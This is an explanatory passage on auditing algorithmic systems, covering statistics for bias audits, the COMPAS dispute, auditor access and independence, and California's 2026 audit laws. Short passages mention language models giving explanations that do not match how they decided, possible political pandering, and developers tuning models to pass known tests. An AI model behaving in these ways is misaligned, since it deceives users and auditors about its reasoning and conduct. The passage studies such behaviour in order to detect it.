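Even a program with no tendency to favour either sex would produce some gap, because of who happened to apply that month. To judge whether a gap is larger than luck would explain, auditors compare it with its *standard error*, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary by chance. If *r* is the share of all applicants who advanced, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of men and women, then:

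*standard error = √( r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )*

Here 380 of 1,400 applicants advanced, so *r* is 27.1 percent and the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. The gap is 10 points, or about 3.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 7,000 audits, so the auditor can rule out chance as the explanation.

A company with a tenth of the applicants might advance 30 of 100 men and 8 of 40 women. The rates and the impact ratio of 0.67 are the same as before, but the standard error grows to 8.3 points, so the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this big nearly one time in four. The data are compatible with anything from women being 25 points behind to women being 5 points ahead.

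The smaller company's result does not show that it treats women fairly, because the audit had little statistical power. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds about two standard errors. If the smaller company's program advanced 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women in the long run, the gap measured in an audit of 140 applicants would exceed that threshold only about one time in five. In an audit of the larger company, it would do so about 97 times in 100. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, an auditor would need around 520 men and 210 women.

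Small samples are a serious problem when auditing for effects on rights, because the smallest groups are often the most at risk. A company may have only 15 applicants who use a wheelchair, too few for any statistical test to reveal much about how the system treats them. The auditor can combine data from several years or from several employers that use the same software, or run paired tests, in which the auditor chooses how many applications to send.

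In very large samples, by contrast, a real gap can pass the four-fifths rule. Suppose 50 percent of 10,000 men and 45 percent of 10,000 women advance to an interview. The gap is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the impact ratio is 0.9, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. At the men's rate, about 500 more women would have had an interview. A careful auditor reports the ratio, the standard error and the number of people affected, since each can be misleading without the others.

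### Looking for causes

Once chance is ruled out, something must explain the gap, but it might not be the program. Suppose the company was advertising two kinds of job, and the auditor splits the records:

| | Men who applied | Men who advanced | Women who applied | Women who advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician jobs | 800 | 280 (35%) | 160 | 56 (35%) |
| Office jobs | 200 | 20 (10%) | 240 | 24 (10%) |
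| Total | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Within each kind of job, men and women advanced at the same rate. The overall gap comes entirely from women applying more often for office jobs, where fewer people advance. The scoring program may therefore not be at fault, but the auditor should still ask why women applied more often for those jobs. If the website recommended office jobs to women, the system caused the gap before any application was scored.

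Splitting the data can also hide discrimination. If the program does mark down career breaks, and the auditor compares only men and women with breaks of the same length, the gap would shrink or disappear because the auditor has removed its cause. Whether to adjust for a factor therefore depends on whether it's a legitimate reason to reject someone, and statistics can't settle that. Burrows's test can help. If people with career breaks do the job just as well, the employer has no good reason to screen out people for taking them.

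A paired test can isolate the effect of the name. Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. In 120 pairs both applications advance and in 320 neither does, so those pairs show no difference. In the other 60, the man's application alone advances 40 times and the woman's 20 times. If names made no difference, those 60 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen little more than one time in 100. Overall, 32 percent of the men's applications and 28 percent of the women's advance, a ratio of 0.875. So women lose some interviews because of the name alone, even though the result would pass the four-fifths rule. This kind of evidence counts most in disparate treatment cases.

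### Why both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right

The argument over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is the best-known example of an audit that failed because of the norm it applied. ProPublica, which accused the program of bias against Black defendants, worked from decision records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in just under 4 percent.

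COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk, and defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters. These are its results for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in its two-year data:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
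| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, 805 were false positives, a rate of about 45%. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low risk. On both measures, the errors favoured white defendants over Black defendants.

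Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the accusation in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the *positive predictive value*, the share of people rated higher risk who were rearrested. That figure was similar for both groups, so a judge could read a higher-risk rating in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. Equality on this measure is called *predictive parity* and is closely related to calibration.

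The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked out why the two sides could look at the same table and disagree. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the measures:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate. *p* is the *base rate*, the share of the group that is rearrested. The equation follows from the definitions of these terms, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, not just COMPAS's predictions of rearrest.

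In this example, a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. It works equally well for both in Northpointe's sense, because 60 percent of the people it flags in each group will be rearrested (a PPV of 0.6). It also misses 40 percent of the people who will be rearrested in each group (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group the base rate is 50 percent, so 500 people will be rearrested, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who will not be rearrested, or 40 percent.

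In the second group the base rate is 30 percent, so 300 people will be rearrested and 700 will not. The score flags 300 people, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly. Those 120 are 17 percent of the 700 who will not be rearrested. People who will not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both.

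In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With rates that far apart, a score that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Some of Northpointe's defenders said ProPublica's cut-off for higher risk was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained with a cut-off of 7.

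Three other groups of researchers independently reached the same conclusion, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Chouldechova also tried the opposite, reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of correct higher-risk predictions then stayed at 59 percent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants, so the same rating no longer meant the same thing for both groups. Broward County made no changes.

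The same conflict arises in hiring. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of *statistical parity*, which requires selecting every group at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows that a program can satisfy statistical parity and have equal error rates across groups only if the base rates are equal or it chooses at random. An employer whose male and female applicants are qualified at different rates therefore can't achieve both without choosing at random.

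Base rates can change, because people may change what they do in response to how a system treats them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and predictive parity can then sometimes coexist. But if obeying the rule is generally harder for one group, the designer has to attach different consequences to the same classification for each group. In a criminal court, that could mean treating defendants with the same rating differently depending on their group, which most people would consider a worse injustice than the one it corrects.

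An audit of effects has good reason to put error rates first, because they describe what happens to people who did nothing wrong. A rating that is equally reliable for everyone doesn't help a defendant who is wrongly rated high risk. But the gap in false positive rates alone doesn't prove that COMPAS penalises race, since different base rates would produce a gap anyway. ProPublica therefore also ran a regression to compare people who were alike in other respects. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later rearrest, age and gender, it found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. That is better evidence, though it assumes that the regression describes the effects of age and the other factors correctly.

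### What the records left out

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that both sides measured arrests because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in base rates partly reflects police behavior, and some of the people counted as false positives or true positives are misclassified.

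Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalyzed the same data using causal methods, which try to separate the effects of race from things merely correlated with it. They found that race raised the scores and that models like COMPAS made the bias in the data worse. They also dispute the common claim that making a score fairer makes it less accurate. A fairer score that is worse at predicting arrests may be no worse at predicting crime, which is what a court wants to know. Their causal findings, unlike this point about arrests, depend on assumptions about what influences what.

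ProPublica also made a mistake in processing its data. To study reoffending over two years, it should have left out everyone it could not follow for that long. It left out only those who weren't rearrested and kept those who were, so the sample had 998 too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that the two-year reoffending rate was 36.2 percent, not 45.1 percent.

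The extra reoffenders in the dataset don't change ProPublica's main finding, about false positive rates, because those rates are calculated only from people who were not rearrested. They do affect the positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe relied on. By the time Barenstein noticed the error, many researchers had already used the dataset without checking how ProPublica built it. He could find the error only because ProPublica had published its data.

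Diakopoulos wants auditors to state what they asked, which thresholds they used and where their data fall short. This partly protects the auditors, since a company has less room to dispute a finding when they have already admitted its weak points. The report on the hiring audit would have to mention the women who gave up on the video, the jobs people applied for and the lack of information on how rejected applicants would have performed.

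### Assistants and agents

COMPAS gives a defendant a score that an auditor can look up years later, but a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT answers whatever people ask it and makes no fixed decision that an auditor could count. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same models in very different ways. An average over all their conversations may not describe anyone's experience. An auditor studying only one use would have to filter a huge number of conversations automatically, and the filter would make mistakes. The auditor may also find out late, or never, what happened after a conversation, because the assistant's developer seldom learns what a user did with the advice.

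An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing one use and building a test for it. For example, people might consult an assistant when a welfare office freezes their payments. To test it, legal aid lawyers could write 200 questions based on real cases, each in two versions with the same facts, one in fluent English and one in the English of someone still learning the language. The auditor would put each version to the assistant ten times, because its answers may vary. Lawyers who can't see which version prompted an answer would then mark whether it mentions the right to appeal. They might find that 78 percent of answers to the fluent versions mention it, compared with 69 percent of answers to the learner versions.

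The auditor should calculate one difference for each question and average the 200 differences, because ten answers to the same question mostly repeat the same information. If the differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 40/√200, or 2.8 points, and the gap of 9 points is 3.2 standard errors. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would overstate the certainty of the result by making the gap 6.4 standard errors. A gap of 3.2 standard errors is still convincing, but with 50 questions it would have been only 1.6, however many times the auditor repeated them.

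Marking 4,000 answers by hand is slow, so auditors may want to use another language model. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who then audits the auditor. The lawyers can partly address this by marking a random sample themselves and reporting how often the model disagreed with them. The test also can't show whether claimants would read the advice, believe it or act on it. To learn that, the auditor would need donated conversations and interviews with the people who had them.

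Developers update assistants often, so a result from March may no longer hold in May. The auditor should record the version, the date and any hidden instructions the deployer added, and repeat the same questions after each update. Keeping some questions secret helps, because otherwise the developer may fix only the answers to the questions it knows about.

Testing more often makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests every week and raises the alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, a perfectly fair assistant has a 93 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm within a year. Vadlamani and colleagues, who want auditing to be continuous, point to statistical methods for sequential decisions, some of which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the auditor tests. They also note that a company can't retrain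 a whole model each time an audit finds a problem, so corrections have to be faster and less complete, and each correction is another change to test.

Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to identify where a decision was made. A recruiter might ask an agent to find ten good candidates. The agent searches professional profiles, drops most of them, writes to 40 people and books interviews with the ten who reply first. The people it dropped were never formally rejected and don't know they were considered. An auditor could still count outcomes if the deployer kept a log of every profile the agent opened, but would have to reconstruct the pool of applicants that a normal hiring audit starts with. The results may also depend on which tools the agent could use and how closely the recruiter checked its work, which an audit of the model alone would miss.

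### Rights that are hard to count

Diakopoulos repeats a warning from Birhane and colleagues that some of AI's effects on society are not suited to audits. Due process can be partly audited, because some of it leaves written records. An auditor of the welfare office can count how many letters gave a specific reason for the freeze, how long appeals took and how many succeeded. But these numbers are easy to misread. Suppose the office froze 1,000 payments, 50 people appealed and 40 of them won. The office could say that 4 percent of its freezes were wrong, and a critic could say that 80 percent were. Neither would know the true rate, because the 950 people who didn't appeal may have been guilty or may not have understood the letter. To estimate it, the auditor could ask an experienced caseworker to review a random sample of those 950 files.

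A review like that can establish whether the office reached the right answer, but claimants have a right to a fair hearing even when the answer is correct. An office could send every claimant a clear letter, hear every appeal within a week and still employ an official who always follows the score. Somebody has to sit in on hearings and read the decisions to find that out.

Dignity is even harder to measure. A claimant may have to explain her spending to a stranger, or prove that she lives alone by letting an inspector count the toothbrushes. A survey could ask whether she felt humiliated, but people who have dealt with an office for years may have stopped expecting anything better, and their answers would make their treatment look better than it is. Interviews capture more of this, but they produce testimony rather than a rate that a regulator could limit.

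Comparing groups can miss wrongful freezes as well as intrusions on privacy. If the welfare office wrongly froze the payments of 11 percent of honest claimants in both the native-born and foreign-born groups, the gap would disappear and the office would pass a test of equal treatment, but one in nine honest claimants would still be without money for the rent.

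## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An auditor could calculate the figures of 4 and 11 percent in the welfare example only because the office shared a year of case files. What an auditor can find out depends on what the audited organisation shares. Who chooses and pays the auditor also affects how far the findings should be trusted.

### Black box, white box and outside the box

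*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With *black-box access*, auditors choose the system's inputs and study its outputs. With *white-box access*, they can also read the model's *weights* (the internal numbers that training adjusts), watch its calculations and train it further to see how it changes. *Outside-the-box access* gives them information about how people built and use the system, such as code, training data, internal test results and deployment details.

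Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Two models trained on the same data can still differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who reads only the training data may suspect a bias but can't establish that the finished model has it. A black-box test measures the model that people face. It also exposes no code, can cover situations that haven't come up yet, and still works after the developer redesigns the model.

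Casper and colleagues warn that developers can adjust a model to pass tests they know about. Cen and Alur are therefore too optimistic in saying that a program will treat test cases as it treats real ones, unlike human recruiters, who can behave well for an auditor. Black-box testers also can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from a filter attached to it, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

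Black-box methods are especially weak at finding the reasons for a decision. This matters for due process because a claimant with a right to an explanation could easily get a false one. One common method changes one input at a time and measures how the score changes, but it often misidentifies the cause. Language models that have to explain their own decisions tend to give reasons that don't match how they reached the decision.

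White-box access can sometimes help rule out a problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Test conversations could fail to reveal this, but if nothing in the model's internal state distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot could hardly pander to either group. An auditor could similarly look inside a hiring program for traces of applicants' sex, although these methods are still imperfect.

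Neither kind of testing reveals what the developer knew or intended, which matters under much of American law. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with outside-the-box access might have found it much earlier.

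| Question about rights | Access that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a woman's name lower an application's score? | Black-box |
| Did women get fewer interviews last year? | Outside-the-box: decision and outcome records |
| Did the office give a claimant the real reason for a high score? | White-box, plus the case file |
| Did the developer know about a gap before release? | Outside-the-box: internal tests and correspondence |
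| Does a model retain a harmful ability its developer tried to remove? | White-box: further training |

### Why logs often matter more than weights

An auditor can't tell from a model's weights how an office uses the model's scores. Suppose the welfare office ends the automatic freeze and lets caseworkers cancel any flag they think is mistaken. The model flags 10 percent of honest claimants among both the native-born and the foreign-born, so an auditor who tests it or inspects its weights finds no difference. But caseworkers cancel 30 percent of these flags for native-born claimants and 10 percent for foreign-born ones. Payments then stop for 7 percent of honest native-born claimants and 9 percent of honest foreign-born ones, and the auditor can find this difference only in the office's records.

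*Can AI be Auditable?* describes a related idea called *reviewability*, which combines thorough documentation with access to logs that put a system's use in context. For the welfare office, a good log would record each case's date, model version, input data, score and the threshold at the time, along with what the caseworker did and how any appeal ended. Auditors can't recover information that was never logged, so a law that relies on ex post audits still needs at least one ex ante rule, a duty to keep logs from the first day.

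Logs are much less useful for finding out what a model *could* do, because they record only what it has already done. The case for white-box access is strongest here. Developers often train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of further training almost completely reversed the effect.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and describe several ways to give auditors more access safely. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights. They can write their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the developer can then run those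 tests on the real ones. For unrestricted access, they can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts would address the remaining risk of leaks, as they do in financial auditing. A developer's own staff may well be a bigger risk than its auditors, because AI companies constantly try to hire each other's researchers.

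The same precautions would suit a welfare office, where the most sensitive material is usually the claimants' files.

### Data on race, sex and disability

To compare how a system treats men and women, an auditor has to know each person's sex, and many organisations have never collected that information. Privacy law can make it harder to start collecting demographic data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids most uses of data on ethnic origin, religion and health, with a limited list of exceptions. There are good reasons for this, since a list of benefit claimants by ethnicity could do great damage if misused.

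An auditor may need data that the model should not use. Campaigners want Denmark to keep nationality out of the inputs to its welfare algorithms. An office could do that and still store nationality in a separate file that only the auditor can open. If the law banned that file too, the model could still penalise foreigners by using their addresses as a proxy for nationality, and nobody would be able to measure the effect.

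Auditors sometimes guess the missing data, for instance by inferring sex from a first name or ethnicity from a surname and address. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. In the hiring example, 300 of 1,000 men and 80 of 400 women advanced, an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor guesses wrong for one in five applicants of each sex, the group labelled "women" will contain 320 women and 200 men. About 24 percent of that group will have advanced, compared with 29 percent of the group labelled "men". The ratio becomes 0.82, and the company passes the four-fifths rule.

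New York City forbids guessing applicants' race or sex in the audits its hiring law requires. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must leave out anyone whose race or sex is unreported, even if the hiring software infers it. An employer with thousands of applicants may therefore have too little usable data. The auditor may then use test data, such as invented applications. But the city gives no guidance on how to create this data, and different choices could produce very different results.

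Asking people directly is more accurate, provided they trust the promise that no recruiter will see their answers. Disability is probably the hardest case, because auditors can't infer it from a name, and applicants who have lost jobs over a disability have good reason not to disclose it.

### What the developer and the deployer each know

Suppose the welfare office has seen the 11 percent figure and wants to know the cause. It could be the old investigation files, an update to the model in March, or the office's own decision to lower the threshold. The software company knows about the files and the update, while the office knows about the threshold, the caseworkers' decisions and the appeals. An auditor who can question only one of them may blame the wrong party.

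The developer may also have data from dozens of cities, which an auditor could pool to study small groups if the cities' contracts and privacy law allow it.

Laws don't always specify whose conduct the auditor should examine. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules leave open whether an audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole process around it. A vendor's tool could pass an audit that never examines how the employer uses it.

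*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a matrix of each party's responsibilities at every stage of a system's life, and interview questions to check whether the parties met them. These would help an auditor who can get the interviews. A deployer should use the purchase contract to require the developer to take part, because the developer has little reason to agree after the sale.

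### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, which gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this problem from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid stations that fail cars. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

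Auditors who sell other services to the same client have even more income to lose. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by 1.5 billion dollars.

Some AI audits have also had limited access or independence. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of only one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring company, helped frame its auditors' questions.

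Cen and Alur use "third party" only for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. Many people use the term for any outside auditor, which hides whether the organisation hired them.

One of several remedies Raji and colleagues discuss is *accreditation*, in which an official body checks auditors' qualifications before they can work. Every audit system they surveyed in which companies choose and pay their auditors has some version of it. Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client. Arthur Andersen, for example, was licensed when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

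A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay, perhaps from a levy on everyone who uses the kind of system being audited. An auditor's next job would then no longer depend on satisfying the last client. This remedy has the strongest evidence of those discussed here, though none of it comes from AI, and the regulator would need enough expertise to match auditors with systems.

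An *oversight board* would inspect auditors' work. The United States created one for financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the Enron scandal. One study found that auditors whose work the board could inspect did better audits than those whose work it could not. A board for AI could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to the companies they examine, and decide whether they must rotate between clients. The evidence on rotation is mixed, since an auditor who leaves after three years takes away detailed knowledge of the client's systems.

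All of this assumes an organised profession, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Center for Democracy & Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff but still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure.

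### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none if the company uses it as proof of good conduct. The German Marshall Fund calls this *audit-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. Google, for example, submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the period covered. The Federal Trade Commission often requires such assessments when it settles privacy cases, but they measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

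Companies can also advertise one good result to distract from a different problem. Clearview AI claimed that its facial recognition was 100 percent accurate for all demographic groups, as measured by a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this didn't address the complaint that Clearview had no right to the face photographs it had collected.

Facebook's civil rights auditors were plainly independent in spirit, but nothing obliged the company to adopt any of their proposals. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace published an 89-page report in July 2020 that called some of the company's decisions serious setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund counts the lack of consequences and of fixed standards among the reasons such audits can end up as publicity.

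### Researchers whom nobody hired

Journalists, academics and campaigners can avoid the conflict of interest over pay because the company didn't hire them. They can also test a system without warning the company, for example by sending in paired applications. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during periods when inspections took place, and a company that knows when its auditor is coming can prepare in a similar way.

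Outside auditors do not need the company's permission to publish. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

Outside auditors have no right to a company's records, and collecting data without permission can get them sued. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview subpoenaed watchdog organisations. Companies can also invoke their terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, against people who collect data automatically. Few universities or newsrooms want to contest such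 claims in court.

Raji and colleagues list legal immunity among the privileges that an audit system can give its auditors. A law could protect outside researchers who test a system in good faith and handle personal data carefully, even if the company's terms of service forbid it. Careful handling matters because a browser extension that copies one volunteer's feed also copies posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Even with immunity, outsiders would have only black-box access and whatever data volunteers donate. Getting records usually requires legal force. In one settlement with Facebook, civil rights groups and their allies had to demand access to study discrimination in its advertising.

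### California's two laws

California's legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits and then dropped them, including from the state's laws on frontier AI and companion chatbots. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the then-pending bill, suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to create such a framework, SB 813 and AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) compares them with an Illinois law, signed in July, that does require audits of large frontier developers.

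SB 813 (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates state-designated auditors called *independent verification organisations*. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and develop procedures for suspending them. They may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but no part of their pay may depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying directly for a favourable result, but a company that dislikes its result can still hire a different organisation the next year.

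The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts gave developers much more protection. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one would have treated it as grounds to presume that the developer took reasonable care. In Shavell's model, such a defence would have reduced the developer's expected penalty and weakened its incentive to be careful, while the final wording leaves most of that incentive in place.

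AB 1405 governs a wider group of auditors. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not examine their own work or hold interests that would impair their independence, but a reasonable fee from the client doesn't count. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of these independence rules.

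The auditor's report must describe its limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. A reader could then see, for example, that the auditor never received the outcome records. However, the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. This is closer to a security attestation than to an audit of effects. An auditor could confirm that the welfare office has a procedure for reviewing freezes without counting how many honest claimants lost their money. A journalist who runs a paired test independently probably doesn't need to register, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Of the remedies Raji and colleagues discuss, California has chosen something like accreditation,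 with modest oversight, but not assigned auditors or a central fund.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, opposed both laws. In a letter about SB 813 two weeks before the signing, it argued that California was designating auditors before deciding which uses of AI need outside checks. It also objected that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors and could diverge from international standards. The criticism about qualifications is fair, because the law leaves them almost entirely to the agency. The objection to timing is weaker, because legislators kept dropping audit requirements partly because credible auditors were scarce, and a profession is unlikely to grow while nobody recognises or requires its work.

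BSA also expected that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because a company facing a lawsuit would want to show one to the court. It asked the legislature to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The final law says only that failure to comply with a standard doesn't alone create liability, so a company without an audit may still have to explain why it didn't get one. BSA would prefer the law to require risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses. Its members would carry these out themselves, so the conflict of interest would remain.

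## Have audits of deployed systems led to change?

Researchers, journalists and public watchdogs have been auditing deployed AI systems for years, though California's register of auditors may not open until 2029. Some of their audits led companies to improve a product within months. In other cases, the correction came years after people had lost money. Auditors have rarely gone back to check whether a fix lasted.

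### Facial analysis software

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its version as Face++. The software classifies faces in photographs as male or female. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, its intended uses included security and photo apps. Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, so they submitted photographs of African and European members of parliament and counted the errors by sex and skin tone. Error rates across the three products were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, but no higher than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

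In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

The second audit also covered two companies that *Gender Shades* hadn't named, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, about as many as the worst product in the original audit, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent. Their overall error rates were only 8.7 and 6.6 percent.

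This comparison suggests that naming a company makes it improve, but the named companies were not chosen at random. The first audit also didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so their error rates may have been falling too, from a higher starting point.

Amazon's response makes the explanation more convincing. According to *Saving Face* (2020), a later study of the same kind of software, Amazon released an update after auditors named it too. On a new set of photographs, companies that auditors had already named showed smaller gaps between groups than other companies did. The improvement therefore probably didn't come only from fitting the software to the first test.

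The improvement may have been narrow, though. For both Amazon and Microsoft, the gaps were smallest in guessing a person's sex, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors publicise. A company could have fixed the publicised task and left similar problems elsewhere in the same product.

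Buolamwini and Gebru counted a product's mistakes, so their audit couldn't establish how many people those mistakes had hurt, how seriously, or for how long. A wrong guess in a photo app is a nuisance, while a wrong guess by a security system could have worse consequences.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

American hospitals offer extra nursing and more appointments to some patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

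In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used algorithms for scoring patients' health needs. They got their data from a hospital that used the software, which gave them detailed records without having to rely on the developer. The data included the information that went into each score, what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, and how sick each patient turned out to be. They took no money from the developer and had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis.

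Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. For the rest of the top 45 percent, the patient's doctor considered whether to enrol them. Race was not an input to the score, yet at the threshold for qualifying automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The cause was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Possible reasons include transport, trust in doctors and discrimination. The algorithm therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients, and the hospital took this as a sign that they needed less help.

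An auditor could easily have approved this algorithm. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same health care costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost, the outcome its developer had chosen. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health instead.

They then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulated correction raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

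No hospital achieved that figure, which came from a simulation that relied on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be. Real software has to predict this. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. These results are a better guide than the simulation to what a new version of the software might do.

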